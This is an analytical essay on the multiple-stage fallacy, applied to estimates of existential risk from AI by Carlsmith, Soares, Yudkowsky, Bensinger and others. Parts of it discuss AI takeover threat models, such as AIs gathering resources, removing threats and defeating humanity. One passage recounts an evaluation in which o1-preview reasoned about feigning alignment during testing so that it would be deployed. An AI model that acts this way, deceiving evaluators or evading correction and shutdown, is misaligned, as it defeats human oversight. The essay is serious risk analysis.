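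Carlsmith did partly concede the point about conditioning. In his replies to Soares, he wrote that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds in which humanity loses all power. Raising the premise's probability from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

### A forecast that went wrong

The usual example of the fallacy is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most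 a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people, as the fuller account in *multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges. The more likely error was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each of the other two. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and given the last two a combined 75%, he would have reached 4.7% instead of 1.6%. With the same 75%, he could have kept his 2% by giving each of the first four about 38%.

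The market price is an imperfect guide to the probability Silver should have used, because traders in March knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages. But there was good reason to expect the stages to be linked. According to Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 Trump had stayed ahead for long enough that the party's nomination rules favoured him. Surviving the early stages therefore helped him pass the later ones, as well as being evidence of his strengths.

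Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. But one upset is weak evidence against the method, because events with a true probability of 2% still happen one time in fifty.

### Where the error comes from

The multiplication itself can't be the mistake. For three claims, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

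This chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however strongly the claims depend on one another. If the answer is too low, either the forecaster used poor probability estimates or catastrophe can happen without some of the steps.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method by pointing to businesses that estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, starting an order and paying. He says that multiplying the rates for each step works fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. Each of these rates is already conditional on the earlier steps, because the business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Forecasters have no similar counts to show how often AI that did a trillion dollars of damage would go on to cause disaster.

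Kaufman was defending his own estimate as well as the general method. He had estimated the chance that future doctors could revive someone preserved by freezing, by multiplying the probabilities of the many things that would have to go right. A commenter in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that this meant conditioning each of about 30 events on all the earlier ones, which would be daunting. If the future turned out stranger than expected, most of the remaining chances of failure would fall, but some might rise. The commenter also disliked the fallacy's name, because it doesn't make clear whether the mistake is using stages at all or using them badly.

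Errors in the same direction compound when probabilities are multiplied. If a forecaster sets each of six conditional probabilities 10% too low, their product will be 47% too low. This can happen if the forecaster lets a doubt about the whole argument lower the figure for every step, when it should reduce the final answer once. Carlsmith had two doubts of this kind. He thought that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI with had been drawn to the subject by their concern about it. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities but didn't say how he spread the adjustment over the premises.

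The effect of missing routes is easier to bound. If a share s of all the catastrophes in question would happen without every listed step, then

P(catastrophe) = P(all the steps happen and lead to catastrophe) / (1 − s).

Carlsmith's last three premises are part of almost any story in which AI takes over, so the catastrophes his list misses are mainly those where there were no strong incentives to build the AI, or where alignment was easy and people failed anyway. In his exchange with Soares, he doubted that these cases made up anything close to half of the risk. Even if they did make up half, counting them would only double his 5% estimate. Soares also expected some catastrophes outside the list, but he attributed only part of his higher estimate to them.

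Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims do require many things to be true. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities would correctly give a tiny number. He argued that a forecaster needs a list that shows how many separate conditions the claim involves without inventing more. If one factor links several steps, it should become a separate premise. In the Silver example, the forecaster could ask directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, while still allowing for the possibility that he would win without being one.

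Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 0.2 chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and that his chance of the nomination was 0.7 if he was and 0.02 if he wasn't. His overall chance was then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.16. Most of the answer now depends on whether he was a very effective campaigner, which people can argue about, and nobody has to guess how much surviving Iowa should change the forecast for the endgame. But the method helps only if the forecaster thinks of the right factor. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates included very fast growth in capabilities and general incompetence in society's response.

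Soares accepted that some arguments require many things to be true, but he thought this applied better to the argument for survival. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* notes that a list of dangers can also mislead, because someone who gives a moderate probability to each of many separate routes to disaster will get a very high total.

### Do the reviewers' estimates show correlation?

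Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for the six premises. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses these estimates to argue that people condition too little. It converts the estimates to log odds and calculates the correlation across reviewers for each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, meaning that a reviewer who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others.

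If each correlation had independently been equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of two or fewer negative ones would have been only 0.4%. The author warned readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The 15 correlations all come from the same few people, so they are not independent. A single reviewer like Soares, whose figures were high for every premise, can push all the correlations up together. The author had also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to split Soares's estimates for three premises across six. The author also wondered whether the calculation would have gone into the post if it had come out the other way.

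A more basic problem is that a correlation between reviewers' estimates is different from a correlation between events. Suppose reviewer A gives each of two steps a 0.9 chance, reviewer B gives each a 0.3 chance, and both regard the steps as independent. Their estimates for the two steps are perfectly correlated, although neither reviewer thinks that one step makes the other more likely. Conversely, if every reviewer gave the same figures, the estimates would not be correlated across reviewers, even if all the reviewers thought the first step made the second much more likely.

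The reviewers' estimates do matter to someone who can't tell which reviewer to believe. If A and B are equally likely to be right, each step has an average probability of 0.6, and multiplying that average over six steps gives 0.6⁶, or about 5%. But the correct method, which is to calculate each reviewer's total and then average the totals, gives about 27%. The answer is higher because the first few steps, if they happened, would be evidence that A was right, which would make the later steps more likely. This is dependence in belief, as in the example of the dinner host with the old map. Anyone combining several people's estimates should therefore average their final answers, or at least keep each person's figures together, rather than average the estimates for each step.

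The post offers an explanation for the pattern that doesn't depend on the 13 correlations. People often use one rule of thumb to judge several premises. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in AI capabilities will think both that alignment is harder and that damage from AI is more likely to end in a takeover. If they then suppose that an early premise turned out contrary to their prediction, they may change their estimate for that premise without reconsidering the rule of thumb.

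Its author considers a different problem more important. If early steps happen when you thought they wouldn't, you have learned that other people understood the world better than you did, and you should move towards their predictions for the later steps even if you can't reconstruct their reasoning. A trader who has lost money three days in a row, each time by betting against the market price of a different company, should hesitate before betting against a fourth. The critics' views about AI are like the market price, because people usually calculate these probabilities during a disagreement.

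The author also gives a mathematical version of this idea using a logical inductor, an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical statements. Suppose a simple procedure produces a sequence of statements consistent with the reasoner's background theory. As the sequence gets longer, the reasoner's probability for the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1. But the theorem only covers the limit, so it can't be used to work out how much someone should have updated after three steps of six. The author rated the post's main claims as 75% likely to be largely correct.

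### When people overestimate conjunctions instead

Psychology experiments point to the opposite bias. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row, returning the marble each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. The chance of winning the second bet is 0.9⁷, or 48%, yet most people preferred it. They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning.

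Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, attributed both results to anchoring. People start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it far enough, so they overestimate conjunctions and underestimate disjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people would be too optimistic about plans with many steps and would underestimate the chance of failure in a complex system, which can break down if any essential component fails.

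These findings are compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy because the two errors arise at different points. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability of each draw, and the draws were independent, but they had trouble combining the probabilities. A forecaster who multiplies combines them correctly but first has to guess them, and may not properly adjust each guess for the earlier steps having happened. So people should mostly overestimate the risk when they judge a whole detailed story at a glance, and mostly underestimate it when they multiply many of their own guesses about linked events, particularly without data on the later steps. Multiplying should work well when there are few steps, or when the rates have been measured, as in Kaufman's example.

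Whether intuitive judgement overestimates or underestimates AI risk also depends on the structure of the problem. People who don't multiply will tend to overestimate the risk if catastrophe requires many things to happen, and underestimate it if survival requires solving many parts. This reasoning about which bias is stronger is based on how the two errors work, and there is little evidence from real forecasts. The LessWrong author had often seen the claim that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low in practice, but had not seen good evidence for it.

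### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

The argument returned in 2025 and 2026, after Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on alignment, and had given the multiple-stage fallacy its name about ten years earlier. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the same institute, wrote a long rebuttal that quotes the review and restates its five stages in a form that Bentham's Bulldog accepted. Each stage is a way in which people might escape, given that the earlier ones have failed:

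1. Nobody ever builds AI systems capable of seizing power: 10%.
2. Training on human ratings of the AI's behaviour makes nearly all of them safe enough: 70%.
3. Researchers find other alignment methods that work, and developers use them: 70%.
4. People catch AIs doing something alarming, shut them down and ban them until someone solves alignment: 60%.
5. The AIs are unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

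Catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He said he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. Even if AIs were misaligned and there had been no warning, he said, it would be far from guaranteed that everyone died. He contrasted this with Silver's forecast, because a candidate who had passed three stages would very probably pass the rest. He also argued that people make the opposite mistake by forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs.

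Harms agreed that reasoning in stages can be useful, but said that calling a figure conditional doesn't protect anyone from the fallacy. He objected especially to a passage in which Bentham's Bulldog took "the outside view" on each step, judging it by general uncertainty rather than the details of the case. Harms replied that by the later stages the forecaster is imagining a very specific world and can't fall back on general impressions. He gave an opposite example, in which someone splits survival over the next hundred years into a hundred steps and gives humanity a 99% chance of getting through each year because that seems modest. The result is a 63% chance of catastrophe. Figures chosen this way can make either outcome look likely, depending on which one the forecaster splits into steps.

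In this estimate, any one success prevents catastrophe, so positive correlation between the failures raises the risk. If ordinary training fails to align AI systems, alignment is probably harder than expected, and other methods are then more likely to fail too. Yet Bentham's Bulldog gives both stages the same 70% chance of success. If, for illustration, the chance fell to 40% that other methods work, 40% that the AIs are caught in time and 5% that they are unable to win, the estimated risk of catastrophe would rise from 2.6% to 9%.

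Harms later added a correction that makes this point more important. Another reader had suggested that Bentham's Bulldog used training on human ratings as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general. If so, much of Harms's criticism of that one technique doesn't apply to Bentham's Bulldog's argument. But a failure at the second stage would also be worse news, because a whole family of methods would have failed.

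Conditioning alone can't turn 2.6% into near-certainty, because with the first two figures fixed, the total can't exceed 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, even if every later escape is certain to fail. Harms therefore also had to argue against the 70% chance that ordinary training would be enough. Bentham's Bulldog had pointed out that rewarding AI systems for behaviour people like has so far produced friendly ones. Harms answered that several chatbots have behaved badly and that the others look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He also argued that training on human approval teaches a system to say what people want to hear. When Harms raised this, Bentham's Bulldog conceded that existing systems were not so much nice as not yet "agentic", meaning they didn't pursue goals of their own.

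Harms also listed disasters that the five stages leave out. A single power-seeking AI might threaten everyone even if most others were aligned, or people might gradually lose control as they compete with AI systems that do everything better. Someone might also use an obedient AI to build a weapon. Bentham's Bulldog had already given misuse a separate probability of 8%, three times his figure for all five stages of misalignment.

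## Does survival require many separate things to go right?

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog asked what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, while Soares asks what would have to happen for people to avoid one. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI in our lifetimes at more than 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. People kept telling him that his view seemed to treat catastrophe as a small target that humanity would have to hit. He replied that survival is the small target, because it requires so many things to go right.

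### Soares's hurdles

Soares sorts the hurdles into three groups:

- The state of the world has to allow a rescue. There must be some way to prevent the world's destruction with an early AGI that developers could realistically align. A leading organisation has to know of this plan, accept it and have time to carry it out, which probably requires either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious and friendly. No government may get in the way.
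- Researchers have to solve the technical problem. The people working on alignment must have a central role in how developers build AGI, work productively, and notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must be able to build on one another's work without a long sequence of steps, or else have a lot of time. Much of the work has to happen before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can avoid deploying misaligned systems until the research is finished.
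- The organisation that gets AGI first has to use it well. Its teams must care about alignment in the right way, and it must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Staff have to spot warning signs and may need a lot of influence to get anyone to act on them. The team mustn't split up, leak its technology, or give away insights that would shorten its lead.

That makes about fifteen hurdles, and Soares says the list is incomplete. He gives no probability for any of them, so nobody can recalculate his figure from its parts. If the fifteen were independent, an average chance of 86% on each would give a 10% chance of clearing them all. With only the three groups, each would need an average chance of 46% to give the same result. Someone who thinks each hurdle looks manageable could therefore still be as pessimistic as Soares, if every hurdle is necessary. But he admits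 that some of them trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make good teamwork or global coordination unnecessary.

Soares's figure leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, although he expects that people who had cleared all these hurdles would handle misuse fairly well. The list also applies only if people have to face the alignment problem under some time pressure. They might avoid it if someone first found a way to run accurate copies of human brains on computers. Soares points out that survival is at least as likely as such an escape, but he considers the escape too unlikely to change his total much.

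A commenter on the post, titotal, pointed out that the list leaves out whether an early AGI that turned against people could defeat them, and thought the probability was quite low. If that probability were 50%, a 95% chance of failing at some hurdle would mean a 47.5% chance of catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to beat. Bensinger argued that evolution never selected brains for science, and that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. A Go program also overtook 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of practice against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than a proof, since a board game is unlike scientific work that depends on physical data. So even in Soares's account, catastrophe requires both that people fail at alignment and that the AI is able to defeat them.

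### Does the conclusion depend on the list?

Soares, who has warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, considers whether he has made the reverse mistake by treating linked hurdles as separate. He agrees that they are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. People who can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. He adds that listing further problems can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

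He thinks that chance is small. During the coronavirus pandemic, he says, the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. He also thinks that only a tiny part of the AI field works on alignment, and that most of those people aren't trying to engage with the problems he considers lethal. As in his comments on Carlsmith, he doubts that a smaller AI disaster would make people act sensibly, because a shock can push a society in any direction. After the 2012 US election, he hoped that voters' discontent would improve both parties, but the 2016 election didn't turn out as he had hoped.

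The table shows how the chance of survival changes with the number of hurdles when competence links them. It assumes that a sufficiently competent humanity would clear every hurdle, and that a less competent one would have an independent 60% chance of clearing each. The figures are invented.

| Number of hurdles | 5% chance of competence | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 49% | 68% |
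| 5 | 12% | 26% | 54% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 30 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

With fifteen hurdles, almost all of the chance of survival comes from the chance of competence. If a critic showed that five of the hurdles were unnecessary, the chance of survival in the first column would rise only from 5.0% to 5.6%. Raising the estimated chance of competence from 5% to 20% would make survival four times as likely and bring the chance of ruin below 90%.

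The list still matters because it supports the claim that a less competent humanity would almost certainly fail. With only two hurdles, people would have a fair chance of clearing both by luck. But once the list has about ten entries, adding more makes little difference, and a forecaster's confidence in ruin depends on how unlikely they think competence is. Soares more or less accepts this. He says his whole argument could fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. He also allows some chance that his model is badly wrong in another way, and a tiny chance that people clear all the hurdles anyway. For his confidence in ruin to stay above 90%, the combined probability of these possibilities must stay below 10%.

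Soares's floor on the chance of survival is also lower than he suggests if competent people could fail. If they had an independent 95% chance of clearing each of fifteen hurdles, they would clear them all only 46% of the time. A 20% chance of competence would then add only about 9 percentage points to the chance of survival. Soares could therefore be much more hopeful about society and still expect ruin, if he also thought alignment would be hard even for a well-run world.

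The evidence about competence is mixed. Officials mishandled testing and equipment in the pandemic, but companies developed effective vaccines in under a year. Since institutions can be good at one task and bad at another, the failures Soares lists are weaker evidence of how developers will handle AI. But this doesn't clearly help the optimist. If competence varies from task to task, success at one is also weaker evidence of success at the next, and the probability of survival is closer to the product of the separate probabilities of success. An optimist needs a reason to think that people will be good at most of these tasks together.

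### How many separate difficulties are there?

Soares mostly agreed with a list of 43 "lethalities" that Yudkowsky had published earlier in 2022, and he too described the argument as disjunctive. The list contains far fewer than 43 separate hurdles. Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to the single requirement that people get several things right on the first critical try. If an AI powerful enough to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. He thought that with unlimited retries, researchers would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

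Many of his technical points describe consequences of that condition. Developers can't correct a system after it does something lethal, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may appear only when an AI is capable enough to win, and several may appear at once if its abilities grow quickly. These points would mostly stop mattering if good behaviour carried over reliably from weak systems to strong ones, so multiplying a separate probability for each would count the same difficulty several times.

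Competition between developers is more clearly a separate problem. A company might discover that its system was plotting against people and refuse to run it, but Yudkowsky expects another company would build a dangerous one a year or two later. Better alignment methods wouldn't solve this if careless developers ignored them.

Other entries on Yudkowsky's list reject possible ways out. He describes two basic approaches to building a safe AI. One is to make it want exactly what people would want on reflection, and the other is to make it accept correction and shutdown even though its values are imperfect. He argues that both fail, for different reasons. Either would be enough if it worked, so catastrophe requires both to fail. If each had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one did would be 36%. He also rejects confining an AI, or setting several AIs to check one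 another. It's a mistake to count these entries as additional ways to fail, because considering another possible escape can't make survival less likely.

Bensinger gave a shorter list of ten reasons in April 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) He thinks people could deal with each difficulty individually, but that together they make the situation very dark. Four of his reasons form a single argument:

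1. Once AI can do science as well as people, it will soon greatly surpass them.
2. Most plans for achieving something extremely ambitious would kill everyone, because they include gathering resources and removing threats.
3. Current training is likely to produce systems that resemble random draws from those plans more than they resemble human planners.
4. People are different because of complicated machinery in the human brain, which developers would have to reproduce or replace.

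These claims support one another, and rejecting one would weaken the case for danger. In that respect they resemble Carlsmith's premises more than Soares's hurdles. Bensinger says, though, that the risk could be high even if some of his claims were false, and he argues that the first claim is itself disjunctive. An AI could surpass human scientists through speed, mathematical ability or more hardware, and any one of these might be enough. An argument can be a conjunction at one level and a disjunction at the next, so we can't infer much about how probable the whole case is from the label "disjunctive".

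Three more of the reasons are nearly the same, since a method for reading a network's goals would help with all of them. Bensinger says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, that networks are opaque and developers can act only on their outward behaviour, and that nobody can inspect a system to confirm what it is thinking about or aiming at. He also lists the poor record of new safety-critical software and the AI field's failure, as of 2023, to take the danger seriously.

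His remaining reason is lack of time. He thought AGI could easily be 5 or 15 years away, and wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned it was 200 years away. Time is therefore a common cause, much as competence is for Soares. It also affects all three of Soares's groups, since an organisation needs time to build an aligned system, researchers need time to do the work, and leaks are dangerous largely because they shorten a developer's lead. Slowing AI development could make many hurdles easier at once.

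### Twenty-four problems on the first try

*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* presents the objection to long lists of hurdles as a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. It begins by distinguishing two stages, one in which AIs are too weak to resist correction and one in which they are strong enough to kill everyone. Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change between these stages. Even if developers anticipate three-quarters of the changes, he says, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and the problems they missed will remain.

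Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.9, and someone describes success as 24 separate requirements. Giving each a respectable-sounding 0.95 and treating them as independent yields

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29.

The forecaster would have to give each requirement a probability of about 0.996 to get the true figure, and most people would hesitate to go that high. Simplicia takes this as a clue that the requirements aren't independent and that someone has divided the problem badly.

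This is weak evidence, because engineers do build things from many parts that each work more than 99.6% of the time, and Bensinger himself points out that most NASA launches succeed even though many things must go right together. Simplicia's calculation also assumes from the start that the true answer is 0.9, which is what she and Doomimir disagree about. The example does show that 0.95 isn't a neutral figure for someone who feels unsure, since multiplying it over 24 requirements gives only about a 29% chance of success.

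Her better argument is an analogy with programs that make pictures from written descriptions. These programs exist, though a sceptic could have argued that nobody could get one to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which colours and compositions people find pleasing, all at once. A network that generalises well from its training picks up many of these abilities together, so a list of them is a poor guide to how hard the task is. If good behaviour generalises in the same way, many of Doomimir's two dozen changes may turn out to be harmless for a single reason.

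A reader replied that nobody got image generation right on the first try. The early programs produced bizarre pictures, and developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. If developers could retry each of the 24 requirements once, with an independent 0.95 chance of success each time, the probability of meeting all of them would rise from 0.29 to about 0.94. Repeated attempts can therefore explain the success of image generators even if the separate abilities weren't correlated.

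Both factors probably contributed, but only one clearly applies to Doomimir's case. His argument is about the first dangerous system, where developers can't retry. Paul Christiano objected to Yudkowsky in 2022 that developers can still learn from experiments and failures before the first critical try, even if they have to succeed on that try. They can deal with most of the hurdles early if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, but practice on weak systems helps much less if the worst problems appear only in strong ones.

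Another reader of the dialogue suggested that a team would give more grounds for hope by repeatedly preventing minor problems than by fixing them after they occur. Repeated fixes show that the team is good at repairs, but on this reader's view they make it less likely that the team will prevent the next problem before it occurs, which a first critical try requires. A type of AI that had few minor problems to begin with would also give more grounds for hope. Success at two hurdles can be strongly correlated when people can repair their mistakes and only weakly correlated when they can't, because preventing mistakes takes different skills from repairing them. Doomimir never answers Simplicia's question about independence, and the dialogue ends with her putting it to the audience.

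### How a list of dangers can mislead

The reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long list of dangers makes disaster look too likely, can arise from the way a forecaster combines the probabilities. Suppose there are ten dangers, each with an 8% chance of destroying humanity. It's tempting to add these up to 80%, but that is correct only if the dangers are mutually exclusive, so that no two of them would ever occur together. If they're independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

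1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

If they all occur in exactly the same cases, it is 8%. A forecaster can avoid the problem by estimating how likely each danger is given that people have escaped all the earlier ones. The calculation then applies the chain rule to survival, and it depends as much on careful conditioning as Carlsmith's did.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities also distorts this kind of estimate. Someone who never puts the chance of failing a hurdle below 10% must conclude that the chance of failing one or more of fifteen independent hurdles is at least 79%. If the true chance for each hurdle were 1%, the combined chance would be 14%. It's hard to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance by intuition when the hurdle is something like a research team keeping secrets.

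Soares can't have made an arithmetic mistake, because he doesn't add or multiply anything, but a list can influence people even without numbers. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people tend to judge an event more likely when its description spells out how it could happen. For example, people tend to give a lower probability for death from natural causes than the total they give for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming fifteen hurdles may likewise make failure seem more likely than asking only whether people will align AI.

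This doesn't show which feeling is closer to the truth. The details may exaggerate the danger, or they may remind people of real problems they had forgotten. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, as in Bar-Hillel's marble bets, so a list could just as easily correct a bias as create one.

One remedy is to describe survival in as much detail as failure. A commenter on Soares's post did some of this by listing ways things could go well that they said the post had left out. Early disasters might prompt a huge effort to prevent worse ones, AGI might be further away than Soares's colleagues believed, or AI might improve slowly enough for people to adapt. Soares does discuss the first possibility, which he rejects as wishful thinking, but he doesn't examine the other two at similar length. Readers have less chance to imagine survival than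 failure when they see fifteen ways to fail and only a couple of ways to escape.

### Whether uncertainty favours survival

Some people answer all such arguments by saying the future is too hard to predict for anyone to be confident of disaster. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's reply that nobody has a 50% chance of winning the lottery just because they will either win or lose. If only a small fraction of the possible outcomes are good, uncertainty about which will occur makes a good one unlikely. Bensinger doesn't regard this as decisive, but he thinks it explains how someone could rationally be so pessimistic.

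The lottery comparison depends on good outcomes being rare, and a person can be uncertain about that too. Aryeh Englander raised this objection with Yudkowsky in a conversation that Bensinger reproduces. Englander accepted that uncertainty within Yudkowsky's picture of the world needn't lower the risk. But he argued that several other informed people had different pictures, in which the risk was much smaller, and that giving those some weight should lower the estimate.

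The calculation favours Englander. Suppose the risk is 99% if Yudkowsky's picture is right and 20% if the optimists are right. A forecaster who gives Yudkowsky's picture an 80% chance should put the overall risk at

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.83.

To stay above 90%, the forecaster must be at least 89% sure that Yudkowsky is right. Doubt about the pessimistic picture puts an upper limit on the total probability, no matter how many hurdles the picture contains.

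Yudkowsky replied that the existence of optimists is almost no evidence about how hard the problem is, because every very hard problem attracts people who underestimate it. He compared them to people who come across a flying machine, fail to see why it can't fly, and offer theories about why it will. Recruiting more of them wouldn't make it fly, and anyone who deferred to them, he argued, could never notice that a situation was hopeless. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the mere existence of optimists, although hard problems also attract people who overestimate them. The optimists' arguments still deserve attention, because the quality of those arguments may well depend on whether the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

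### The same disagreement in the later debate

The debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeated this disagreement about whether disaster or survival requires many separate steps. Bentham's Bulldog argued that the many controversial steps in the story of disaster were a reason to doubt it. He pointed out that if things have a 90% chance of going wrong at each of five stages, the chance that they go wrong at all five is only 59%. Harms replied that the story in which humans stay in power also rests on many assumptions, and that people should doubt that they have identified all the ways it could fail.

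Both descriptions can be accurate, because each escape that Bentham's Bulldog describes may itself require many things to go right. His third stage, the discovery and use of better alignment methods, covers most of Soares's eleven technical and organisational hurdles. He gives this stage a 70% chance of success. If it required clearing all eleven hurdles, the average chance of clearing each one, given success at those before it, would have to be about 97%. Soares would regard that as absurdly high for institutions like the ones he describes. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that most of the hurdles don't need to be cleared, or that whatever makes alignment tractable would solve many of them at once.

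The fourth stage, a 60% chance that people catch dangerous AIs in time and shut them down, again depends on people's competence. Soares doubts that people would respond so well. If he is right, the same incompetence could cause failure at both the earlier stages and this one, and 60% is too high for cases where the earlier stages have already failed, which are the cases where this stage matters.

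Harms doesn't claim that survival is hopeless. He says MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that slows AI down enough for alignment research to catch up. This would ease the shortage of time that connects many of the hurdles, but governments would have to be highly competent to agree on a ban and enforce it. Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about alignment itself because they spent years looking for solutions and found none. Their failure is evidence that the technical hurdles were hard for them, and weaker evidence about what a much larger effort would achieve.

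## What would make the parts hard or easy together?

MIRI's researchers found no way to align AI, but what we can infer from this about the parts they didn't work on depends on which common causes make the parts hard or easy. Carlsmith's candidates for these causes in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* included fast growth in capabilities, incompetence in society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. Two other possible causes are the way networks generalise from training and the use of AI systems to do alignment research. Each cause affects some parts more than others, and some may make one part easier while making another harder.

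### Difficulty as a single scale

The simplest view is that alignment has one overall difficulty, which nobody knows yet. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a spectrum of scenarios from very easy to impossible. He informally compared them to tasks such as building a steam engine and settling whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this spectrum into a scale. It defines each level by what would be enough to align an AI that could transform the world.

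| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training on human ratings |
| 3 | Adding ratings from an AI that stands in for people |
| 4 | Ways for people to supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems helping to improve the supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also reads the network's internals |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
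| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

The author orders the methods so that each should solve every problem the earlier ones solve, and more. If training on human ratings would be enough, more advanced supervision would be too.

If the same idea held for the parts of alignment, researchers would solve every part up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The parts would then have the strongest possible positive correlation, and the chance of solving all of them would equal the chance of solving the hardest one, which is the upper Fréchet bound. Suppose researchers have an 80% chance of learning to supervise work they can't judge unaided, and a 60% chance of learning to read a network's aims from its internals. If both problems lay on a single scale of difficulty, researchers would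 have a 60% chance of solving both and an 80% chance of solving at least one. If the two were independent, those chances would be 48% and 92%.

The scale's author calls the ordering a personal attempt and warns that reading a network's internals, although it comes later on the scale, might turn out to be easier than supervising superhuman work. Researchers could then have good tools for reading networks before they can supervise such work, but they would not have reached level 6, because the method at that level needs both.

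A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes a case with features of two levels. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview model to put a given goal above everything else. The model reasoned that it should choose a particular strategy during testing so that it would be deployed, and then pursue its main goal. Deception in the service of a long-term goal is typical of level 6, but closer supervision of the model's reasoning could have caught it, which is typical of level 4. Because the testers prompted the behaviour, the case is weak evidence of how often models would do this unprompted. It suggests, though, that how far ahead a system plans and how well it hides its plans can vary separately.

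If difficulty has several dimensions, a single rating doesn't show which kind of work is missing. In one possible world, AI systems are honest but do research so advanced that nobody can check it for mistakes. In another, people can check all the work, but the systems behave well only until they have a chance to seize power. A forecaster might rate both worlds "medium" difficulty, yet the methods that would save people in one might be of little use in the other.

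### How training generalises

Developers can test an AI system in only a fraction of the situations it will meet, so most parts of alignment depend on how training carries over to the rest. If networks usually learn what their developers intended, small flaws in the reward do little harm, good behaviour survives in new settings, and experiments on weak systems are a fair guide to strong ones. Carlsmith gives this possibility some weight, writing in his exchange with Soares that "maybe they just do what you train them to do". If networks usually learn something else that earned the same reward, all of these parts get harder. Preventing misuse is an exception, since a network that readily learns what its trainers intend will also learn harmful behaviour from a trainer who intends it.

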